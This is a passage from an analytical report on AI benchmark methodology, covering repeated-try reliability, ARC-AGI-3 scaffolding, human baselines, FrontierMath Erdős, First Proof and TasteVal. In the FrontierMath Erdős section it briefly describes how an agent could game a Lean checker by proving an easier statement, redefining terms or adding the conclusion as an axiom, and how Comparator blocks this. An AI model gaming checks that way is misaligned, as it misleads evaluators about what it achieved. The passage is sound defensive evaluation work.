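That 86% matches the exam's figure only by coincidence, because the exam required 16 correct answers. If their errors were independent, the top models would have managed about 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. They did much better because their errors cluster on particular questions.

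Two models can each score 97% on 100 questions but fail in different ways. One might fail the same three questions every time, while the other has a 3% chance of failing any question on any try. If a question counts as passed only when all four tries are right, the first model still scores 97%, but the second averages 89%. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the first pattern, as its score falls only from 97.8% on one try to 97.5% when all four must be right. With independent errors, it would have fallen to 91.5%.

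Repeated tries aren't independent because they all start from the same question, image and trained model. Random sampling varies the wording and the steps to the answer, but if the model can't make out a key that lies partly behind another, it will probably miscount on every try.

Rewording the question or changing the picture breaks up much of this pattern. Gemini 4 Carbon passed all four tries on 93.8% of individual questions. If failures on the four questions in a group were unrelated, it would pass 77.4% of whole groups, and it actually passed 80.5%. Testers looking for unreliable behaviour therefore learn more from variants than from repeats alone.

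The stricter measure also widens the gaps between models, but it is noisier. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.4 points on one try and by 18.7 points on 16. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the published margins of error put those leads at about 3.2 and 4.3 standard errors, so the lead that is four times as wide is only about a third stronger as evidence of a difference.

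### Do these failures show a missing general ability?

The ARC Prize Foundation argues that people can reason about things they know nothing about, while models reason well only in areas where they have enough background knowledge and were trained with exact feedback. Its best evidence is the history of ARC-AGI-1. Models trained on ever more text made little progress on the test for about five years, and then models that reason at length began to solve it. Since the test picked up a real change in how models work, it probably measures more than skill at coloured grids. Opus 4.7's failure on cd82 also looks like a failure to reason, because the model had found both facts it needed.

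The same game, cd82, also became evidence for the opposite view. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past its first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six when OpenAI had it keep its reasoning between moves and condense long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score tripled. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, but not software built with knowledge of the benchmark.

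The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best score as 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should succeed in the standard setup too. But its human players did not play under those conditions, because they remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next.

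The failures in Humanity's First Exam look like problems with seeing particular images. Memory doesn't explain them, because each question needs only one reply. A model that couldn't count objects should fail most variants of a counting question. But when one of the 12 best models made any mistakes in a group of four variants, it usually made them on just one. Different models often failed the same variant. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant, and the other three caused few problems. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its strictest score by only 3.1 points on vision, compared with 42.4 on mathematical and rule-following questions.

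Poor perception is a weaker explanation for models' low scores on ARC's games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of the game tr87 without hand-built software around it and 97.1% with it, so it must have been able to read the screen. On another game, bp35, its score stayed at zero with the same software.

Cost can also hold scores down. The tester limits models to five times the human number of actions because a full run costs tens of thousands of dollars. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt plus $5 for a win. A tight budget can't explain this model's low standard score, since every standard run cost more than the matching run with the adapter. A higher action limit might have changed the score, but nobody tested that.

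Limited hardware is less of an obstacle than it was. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that an open model on a single graphics card scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The model had no training on the test games, but it had software for this task, including files where it recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses.

Before launch, the foundation expected models to need far more actions than people even when they won. GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. That position is consistent, because a system could pass a narrow test without having a general ability, even if failing the test could prove that the ability was missing. But failure could prove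 this only if any system with the ability would pass under the test's conditions, and the results with the two setups show that this assumption was wrong for ARC-AGI-3. Failure on an easy task is better evidence of a particular weakness, which a tester can identify by changing the memory, the image or the budget one at a time.

### Checking that people really find the tasks easy

At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize (2026) announced that "Humans score 100%", although the average player scored lower. About ten members of the public tried each game at a centre in San Francisco, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Players won 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

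Difficult games can pass the two-out-of-ten rule. If only a fifth of the population can finish a game, there is a 62% chance that at least two of ten random players will. The median action count for each level also leaves out everyone who failed it, so a model that scores 100% has matched the typical successful player, who is better than the typical player.

Even a study with many participants can have few attempts at each task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a study of ARC-AGI-1 with 316 participants, who together averaged only a little over four attempts at each of 400 public tasks.

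In Humanity's First Exam, people averaged 80.3% on the original questions. After the team removed faulty questions and those that people found hard, the average was 90.8%, still below the best models' scores on a single try. The team calculated the 90.8% from the same answers it had used to choose the questions, so new participants would probably score lower. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. If a person's errors were independent, 90.8% accuracy per question would mean getting all four questions in a group right only 68% of the time. The exam therefore can't show that people are more consistent than models.

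People and models found different things hard. People did best on questions about images and worst on mathematics and rule-following, and the models did the reverse.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, argues that test makers should establish that people can solve a task, independently of whether models fail it. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from images, had 30 adults answer the same 60 questions. The paper says that this convenience sample shows whether the questions make sense but doesn't estimate the general population's ability.

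A test maker can avoid most of these problems by using one group of people to select the questions and another to set the human baseline. If thirty new people each answered all 544 questions of Humanity's First Exam, at a minute per question, they would need about 272 hours in total. At $25 an hour, that would cost $6,800, a little over a third of the price of GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3.

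## Setting unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check

The answer to an open problem can't leak because no one knows it, but this also means a computer must be able to check solutions without an answer key. Epoch AI runs two benchmarks of this kind. FrontierMath: Open Problems requires an object, such as a polynomial with an unusual property, that is hard to find but easy to test. FrontierMath Erdős requires a complete proof that a program can check step by step.

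Unsolved problems can be much harder than the hardest questions with known answers. GPT-6 Astra, which had saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. The test maker also doesn't need a human baseline, since people by definition score zero on unsolved problems.

### What a proof assistant checks

Paul Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

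Someone poses this question in the proof assistant Lean by writing it as a precise statement, using definitions from a shared library called Mathlib. A model then writes a proof in Lean. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each one follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. The proof can be any length, and no person has to understand it.

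Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the question Erdős asked. In problem 1, the fraction has to be the same for every set. If the formal statement let the fraction vary from set to set, it would be trivially true, because a small enough fraction always works. Lean would accept a very short proof, and the model would get credit for solving a 95-year-old problem.

A formal statement can differ subtly from the question it is meant to express. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it settled nine of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) counts only four of those problems as unambiguously resolved. One of the others asked about the "density" of a set, roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. The agent disproved the statement under one definition of density and proved part of it under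 another, and a third version is still open. A mathematician therefore has to compare each formal statement with the original question, preferably before any model attempts it.

### Running FrontierMath Erdős

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, maintains a website that lists Erdős's problems. He had previously criticised using the list as a benchmark, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. For FrontierMath Erdős, he and Tom Adamczewski tried to fix this by choosing the important problems in advance:

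1. Bloom went through the 652 problems still open in August 2026 and picked those he considered the most difficult and interesting. A solution by a person had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. His choice covers 65 numbered problems, which became 68 separate conjectures.
2. Google DeepMind's public library of formal conjectures supplied 50 of the Lean statements. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked them.
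3. Every model works in the same scaffold, with a command line, mathematical software and a store of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It has no internet access and gets no human guidance.
4. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.
5. To score a point, the model must submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation.

An agent could also try to fool the checker. It might prove an easier, similar-looking statement, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or add the conclusion as an axiom. Comparator, a program from Lean's developers, guards against this by comparing the statement and its definitions with trusted copies. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel, outside the agent's workspace. Bugs in Lean could still let a false proof through, though Epoch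 AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) predicts that this will be extremely rare.

#### The first scores

Epoch published results for five models on 1 September 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. OpenAI's two older models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0%, as did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

One of Astra's solutions was to problem 74, about colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that an infinite network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part was very nearly two-colourable. Astra proved that three colours are enough if the finite parts are sufficiently close to two-colourable. Its other solution was to problem 126, about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set.

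Astra had two successes and the other four models had none, but this is weak evidence that Astra is the best of the five. If all five were equally good and the two successes were distributed at random, a single model would get both about a fifth of the time. Epoch's extra attempts are stronger evidence, because Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four, each time for less than $300. An equally able model would almost certainly have solved them too. The six solutions to problem 74 also seem to contain three distinct arguments, which would be unlikely if Astra were recalling a proof from its training data.

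The spending limit affected the score as well. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half the real ones. Astra disproved problem 1 in the same run, but the true cost was $405, which was over the limit, so Epoch didn't count the result. With a limit of $500, Astra would have scored 4%.

With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution, compared with roughly $10,000 in the standard run. It made another 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them.

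Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems (25%) had been solved by 29 October 2026. That count includes solutions from Epoch's extra attempts and from outsiders working with or without AI, so no single model has scored 25%.

### Checking an object instead of a proof

FrontierMath: Open Problems has a separate checking program, or verifier, for each problem. One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. There are far too many possible grids to search, but a computer can check a proposed grid in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited a team of three people and Claude with finding it.

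The benchmark began with 14 problems in January 2026 and had 50 by the end of July. Mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board rates them on a four-step scale from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough". For the pilot set, contributors guessed that the best-suited mathematician would need between a week and ten years of full-time work to have a 50% chance of solving a problem, but they warned Epoch AI that these guesses might be no better than noise.

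This format can confirm that an object exists, but not that none does. For example, if a benchmark had used Problem 74 and required the network that Erdős suspected existed, the task would have been impossible, and Astra would have got no credit for discovering why. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the Open Problems have no solution that the verifier could accept, so even a perfect model might solve only 60% of them.

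Verifiers can also be wrong. In July 2026, Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers might not reliably recognise correct solutions. One asked for an algorithm to decide whether a knot can be undone by passing the string through itself once, and had been the pilot's example of a breakthrough. Other verifiers test an algorithm on a sample of difficult cases, so passing is strong evidence that the algorithm always works, but not proof.

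#### What Lean costs the model

Epoch used verifiers anyway because some branches of mathematics aren't yet in Lean's library, and a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved Erdős's unit distance problem in 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. The later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the prose version could cite.

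A low score on FrontierMath Erdős may therefore reflect difficulty with formalising proofs as well as with the mathematics. Formalising is probably becoming less of an obstacle. OpenAI provided complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the results it released in October 2026, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that AI's skill at formalising proofs was changing the field. The alternative is to have experts read proofs written in prose, as First Proof (2026) does.

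For a new benchmark, Lean is the better default if the statements are easy to formalise, because one checker works for every problem and a model can succeed by either proving or disproving the conjecture. Custom verifiers suit problems whose natural answer is a mathematical object rather than a proof. They also let a test maker measure how well a model finds that object separately from how well it writes formal proofs.

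### Five objections to announced solutions

Before either benchmark existed, most evidence that AI could solve open problems came from company announcements. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Terence Tao gave four reasons why such announcements fall short of a controlled study. Adamczewski and Bloom list them and add a fifth:

1. Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
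2. They often don't disclose the cost or the number of attempts.
3. The amount of human help is unclear.
4. Much of a solution may already have been in the literature.
5. Nobody has tested different models on the same problems under the same conditions.

The first two objections apply to the ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes solutions to several Erdős problems. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI said each cost under $2,000 but didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

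In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

| Objection | FrontierMath Erdős | FrontierMath: Open Problems |
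|---|---|---|
| Unreported failures | Answered: Epoch reports a result for every conjecture | Partly answered: the list is public, but Epoch stopped displaying failed attempts in June 2026 |
| Hidden costs | Answered: $300 limit and published costs | Partly answered: Epoch limits its own runs, but outsiders can spend any amount |
| Human help | Answered: models work alone | Partly answered: Epoch relies on the solvers' own accounts |
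| Earlier literature | Partly answered: nobody knew a full solution, but parts may have existed | Partly answered, for the same reason |
| No comparison of models | Answered, while the conjectures remain open | Not answered: Epoch retires solved problems and gives no percentage scores |

It is hard to judge afterwards how much humans contributed to a solution. One of the Open Problems asked for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a rare kind of symmetry, called M23. When a team found one in August 2026, an author said it would probably be impossible to separate the human and AI reasoning sharply. Epoch credited the solution to humans. A month later it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was essential but didn't work alone, and advised anyone who needs a yes-or-no count to treat those as AI solutions. Relabeling a solution could therefore change the count of AI solutions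 without any change in the mathematics.

A fixed benchmark can't fully resolve the objection about earlier literature, because "open" means only that nobody had put together a complete solution. A famous problem may need just a small change to an old method that everyone overlooked. Experts have to read the solution to find out, which can take months.

The controls let FrontierMath Erdős measure how often a model succeeds under modest, known conditions, but they also mean that its scores will usually understate what a determined team can do with the same model. A company can spend far more than $300 on one problem, let its mathematicians steer the search and try again after every failure.

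### What success rate do 372 results imply?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an internal model's results on 372 open problems, with much more information than came with the August release. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on advice from an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%.

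Those figures allow several success rates:

| What counts as success | Number of problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean proof of the result | About 156 | 3.9% |
| A full solution with a complete Lean proof | Between 19 and 156 | 0.5% to 3.9% |

The last row is a range because the published percentages don't show how many of the Lean proofs belong to full solutions. It is also the closest to FrontierMath Erdős's rule that only a formal proof of the whole conjecture counts. Astra's 3% falls within the range, but that doesn't show the two models are equally good. OpenAI's model was newer, its problems came from a different list, and it didn't have to produce the formal proof within a $300 budget.

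The choice of list can greatly change the success rate. The 372 problems include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models ranked as most important, or 18%. Leech and colleagues also mention an earlier OpenAI announcement with a success rate of 45%. Anyone quoting such a rate should say who chose the problems and whether they chose them before the model tried them.

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. The $10,000 per solution in Epoch's standard run is within that range. But the most striking result, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, didn't come from the standard procedure and may have cost much more.

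The release also partly answers the other objections. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent, which leaves little room for human steering. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

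#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it on 20 November 2026 with the help of internal Claude models.

This success shows that people working with AI can solve some problems of this kind, however many attempts failed before it. But outsiders can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many comparable problems Anthropic had tried, how much it spent and which ideas were Alpöge's.

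Neither benchmark could have recorded the proof as a success, which shows that a test of open problems can miss the biggest result of the year if the problem isn't on its list. The hypothesis isn't among Bloom's 68 conjectures. It couldn't have been one of the Open Problems either, because a verifier could check only a counterexample, and mathematicians didn't expect one to exist.

A test builder should therefore look at both announcements and results on a fixed set of problems. Announcements show the most that anyone has managed so far, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a fixed set as a "denominator" that shows how common such results are. A mathematician deciding whether to spend $300 on a problem of her own needs to know how common they are, while a government asking whether AI could break a long-standing mathematical barrier would learn more from the announcements.

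### Why the scores are hard to read

#### Zeros and sudden jumps

Four of the five models scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős, so the benchmark can't rank those four or show how close they came. A model with a 2% chance of solving each of the 68 conjectures would still score zero about a quarter of the time. Scores may jump with a single new model, just as OpenAI's October release settled many of the conjectures at once.

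Easier problems of the same kind would help. The Open Problems pilot had "warm-up" versions with known solutions, which models could generally solve even when they made no progress on the open versions. Another benchmark, OEIS Open, has 492 formal conjectures about number sequences. Many of them may not matter much to mathematicians, but a larger set with easier problems would show improvement sooner. A test maker could report results on such a set next to those on the important problems, without averaging the two.

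Awarding partial credit would be harder. A mathematician would value a proof that one of the 68 conjectures implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. FrontierMath Erdős gives no points for such a proof, because Lean can check that the implication holds but not whether it is interesting.

#### Unequal problems with equal points

Each conjecture counts equally towards the score, whether it needs a new theory or a small trick, and nobody knows which until someone solves it. The problems also overlap. Seven concern Sidon sets, in which every pair of numbers has a different sum. Bloom thinks it unlikely that one insight would settle all seven, but if it did, a model's score would rise by ten percentage points. Three more conjectures are alternative answers to one question about colouring the plane, so proving one disproves the other two. The 68 conjectures therefore provide less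 evidence than 68 unrelated ones would.

Judgements of importance can shift as well. The first Open Problem that AI solved was a conjecture published in 2019 by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it. Brian had rated it moderately interesting, and Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* described the solution as worth publishing in a specialist journal. In July 2026, Epoch removed the problem, having decided in hindsight that it wasn't notable enough. Epoch may be right, but a problem can look easier and less important once someone has solved it. A test maker should keep the original rating on record and apply any new standard to the unsolved problems too.

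#### Mostly one kind of mathematics

Erdős worked mainly on number theory and combinatorics (the study of finite structures such as networks). Bloom's selection also leans towards his own interests. Each statement must be expressible using the definitions in Lean's library or short additions to them. The Open Problems lean towards the same two fields because they often ask for concrete objects. AI may be unusually good at the mathematics that a computer can check most easily. If so, these scores would overstate its ability at research.

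Both benchmarks also supply the question, and choosing the question may be the harder part of research. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who sits on the Open Problems editorial board, writes that in his own work, discovering what the key intermediate statements should be is often much harder than proving them. A model has to find some of these statements to write a long proof, but in these benchmarks it never has to decide which problem is worth solving.

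A solution may take longer still to become useful. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. But he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do more with them, and that some of this work would have practical value.

Outside mathematics, a program can rarely settle an open question. It can time a new algorithm or test whether some code works, but testing a theory about what causes a disease requires experiments on cells or patients. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore only indirect evidence that a model can do research in biology or economics.

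### How long the supply of problems will last

A quarter of Bloom's conjectures had solutions by the end of October 2026, two months after Epoch announced the benchmark. At that pace, solving the other 51 would take about six more months. It could take much longer, since the easiest were probably solved first, or one new model could solve most of them in a week.

Once a solution is public, it can enter later models' training data, so Epoch plans to drop any conjectures solved before a model's training cut-off and compare all models on the rest. It hadn't needed to by 29 October, because the latest cut-off of any tested model was June 2026.

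This correction removes leaked solutions but also erases earlier achievements. All five conjectures that Astra solved are among the 17, so its score on the remaining 51 is zero, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a newer model then solved three of the 51, the filtered results would show it ahead of both models, but not that Astra had outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol. The original scores need to stay visible, each with its date.

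Open Problems has a similar difficulty. Epoch retires a problem as soon as anyone solves it, so each solution shrinks the benchmark. Replacing a problem takes considerable work, because a mathematician has to propose a new one and someone has to write and test its verifier. Epoch sells access to the verifiers to help pay for this work. OpenAI was the only buyer as of September 2026.

Unsolved problems are plentiful. In October, more than 3,600 of those that OpenAI posed to its model still had not even a partial result. Problems that many mathematicians have tried and failed to solve are the ones that make a success meaningful, and they are scarcer because it takes years of failed attempts to show that a conjecture is hard, even if someone wrote it in an afternoon.

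A test maker can get more out of a limited supply of unsolved problems by running all the models of interest on them within a few days, before solutions start to circulate. At $300 per attempt, running five models once on each of 68 conjectures would cost at most $102,000. Reserving some of the budget for repeat attempts on any conjecture that only one model solves would also help, since Astra succeeded in only one of three tries on two of the five conjectures it solved.

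## Setting research questions that experts must grade

Much research produces an argument, a plan or a judgement that no program can check. Even in mathematics, most proofs are written in prose, and some good questions have no single right answer to put in an answer key.

The mathematicians Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov set such a question in 2026. Several weights add up to 1, and each counts only if its own coin lands heads, which happens with probability p, so the average total is p. They asked for which values of p the chance of reaching at least that average is always at least p, whatever the weights. This fails for p = 0.4, because with three equal weights at least two coins must land heads to reach the average, and the chance of that is only 35.2%.

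Milojević and Sudakov proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. An AI system proved it for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for some other fractions, and found counterexamples for all other values between 1/3 and 1. Both results are partial, and each covers values of p that the other does not. Three referees judged the AI's work correct and partly new, which they could not have determined from an answer key.

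### How First Proof built up its rules

First Proof is a project run by the mathematicians Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams. *First Proof* (2026) proposes testing models on questions that came up in mathematicians' own work and that they have solved, but whose solutions they have not yet posted online. Referees can then compare a model's answer with a known proof, and the model can't find a published solution.

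The organisers released ten questions with encrypted answers in February 2026 and let anyone work on them for a week, but did not grade the solutions. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and it was hard to tell how much people had steered the AI. The next two batches had much stricter rules.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
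|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Time allowed | One week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Systems | Open to anyone | Four | Five |
| Grading | Informal discussion | One of four grades per answer | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, with penalties |

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the June procedure:

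1. Each contributor wrote a full proof and recorded in advance what was new in it and how hard it had been to find. Another expert refereed the proof.
2. Contributors tried their problems on several models through a service that kept no data. The organisers dropped two problems, one because a model reduced it to a known result and the other because a search turned up a paper that nearly answered it.
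3. First Proof ran the four systems itself, with no human help. It accepted only publicly available models and software that calls them.
4. The organisers gave the answers animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and sent each to two or three of 30 referees.
5. Referees rated each answer as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a reject. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

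The score depends on whether revisions are minor or major, so the organisers gave referees a test for telling them apart. A revision was minor if the referee was so sure a specialist could fix the gap that nobody would need to check the fix.

The four systems produced 39 answers, and seven of the ten problems got at least one pass. How long people had taken to solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether AI could solve it. Larry Guth had solved his problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes in about two weeks, using a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it. Three specialists had taken four to five weeks to solve a problem about a heat equation with random noise, and one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees.

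#### Correct proofs with missing credit

Richard Schwartz contributed another June problem, a variant of a result about paper Möbius bands that he had published in 2025. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Two of them did not cite his paper, even though they reused its labels for lines and points. The third cited it only as background for another part.

All three passed, although referees wrote that a journal would probably have rejected one of them outright. Under the rules, a correct, comprehensible proof couldn't be graded below minor revisions, however bad its citations. A single grade covered both the mathematics and the scholarship until October, when the organisers split it into three scores.

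### Nine out of ten, for $1,888

For the October batch, thirty reviewers met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that they scored each answer's correctness from −1 to 1, and that an average of 0.5 or more counted as correct. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the systems and the models they use. The ranges below are exact 95% confidence intervals for the success rate underlying each result, assuming the ten problems are a random sample of similar ones.

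| System | Main models | Correct, out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 | 56% to 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 35% to 93% |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 12% to 74% |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 | 0% to 31% |

ProofCouncil, a harness from a mainly academic team, solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra did with a single prompt per problem. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run and the single prompts cost $36 in all, so each extra solution cost about $926. MerLean, which used Astra as its base model, solved fewer problems than Astra did alone, so extra software doesn't guarantee a better result.

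The interval for nine out of ten runs from 56% to 99.7%, so ProofCouncil might fail on almost half of such problems or on hardly any. Ten problems are also too few to show that it beats plain Astra. Even if it solved everything Astra solved and two more, two equally good systems that differed on two problems would produce a split that one-sided half the time by chance. The evidence for a gap between the frontier systems and the open-weight one is much stronger. First Proof reports that Humanize's answers, which cost about $2,000, all contained major errors, and that reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

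First Proof also says that frontier systems improved, because ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, but these counts are weak evidence. Equally good systems would show a gap as large as seven versus nine by chance more than half the time, and ProofCouncil lost one answer in June to a technical failure. The later round also used different problems and allowed longer proofs. The fall in ProofCouncil's bill, from about $3,200 to $1,888, is easier to trust.

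#### Paying systems to stay silent

Negative scores give a system a reason to withhold a doubtful proof. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0, a system should submit only when its answer is more likely right than wrong. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this scoring takes into account the burden of reading an incorrect proof.

Siege, which Anthropic supplied, declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. Astra got seven right and three wrong. Siege had less than half as many correct answers, but the difference is smaller for a mathematician with no time to read bad proofs, because 60% of Siege's submissions were correct, against 70% of Astra's. A test maker who penalises wrong answers should publish the number of wrong answers alongside the number of right ones.

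#### Citations and writing

Reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's ten. Both results improve on June, when reviewers flagged citation faults in eight of ten answers from OpenAI's earlier model. Exposition was worse, with about a third of ProofCouncil's answers getting a negative average score for it, although nine of the ten were correct.

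These scores matter to anyone who wants to build on the result. A correct proof that is hard to follow takes other mathematicians days to understand, and one that omits its sources may present an old idea as new.

### Questions that strangers left unanswered

First Proof needs mathematicians to hold back their own results, which limits it to a few problems at a time. *UQ* (2025) uses unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange network. These are plentiful and cover many subjects, and the people who posted them wanted to know the answers.

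A question can also go unanswered because it is vague or dull. *UQ* therefore filters its questions using fixed rules, a language model and human reviewers. Language models acting as "validators" then look for faults in candidate answers without a reference answer, on the theory that a model may recognise a bad answer to a question it couldn't solve itself. People check the answers that pass. *UQ* includes examples of both correct and incorrect answers that passed the validators.

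Even a good validator accepts many wrong answers when right ones are rare. Suppose a model answers 500 questions and gets 25 right. A validator that accepts 80% of the right answers and only 5% of the wrong ones will accept 20 right answers and about 24 wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted answers will be wrong. The validator's pass rate should therefore never be used as the benchmark's score.

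Checking answers by hand is also harder in UQ than in First Proof, because the referee has no known solution to compare them with. UQ is useful for collecting promising answers for specialists to look at, but it is a slow way to compare two models.

### Testing research judgement

All these tests supply the question, but a researcher also has to decide which projects are worth starting and which experiment to run next. Two benchmarks, released in August and October 2026, test parts of that judgement. The best model beats strong experts on one and falls well short on the other.

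#### Choosing experiments: TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids the need for graders by running the experiments that models propose and measuring the results. Its eight tasks are problems in AI development, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on one GPU and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can't score higher just by being better at programming.

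Each run has 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same limits with the same Coder, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They compared how quickly the model and the expert reached the same score. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a result that the model reached in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123. Since December 2025, the best multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of the final result, regardless of speed, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Recent models have therefore mainly become quicker at reaching good results.

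The transcripts show that the strongest experts are still better at telling real gains from noise. They first measured how much a result varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the experts' submissions, so the tasks may not reward invention.

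#### Choosing between proposals: TASTE

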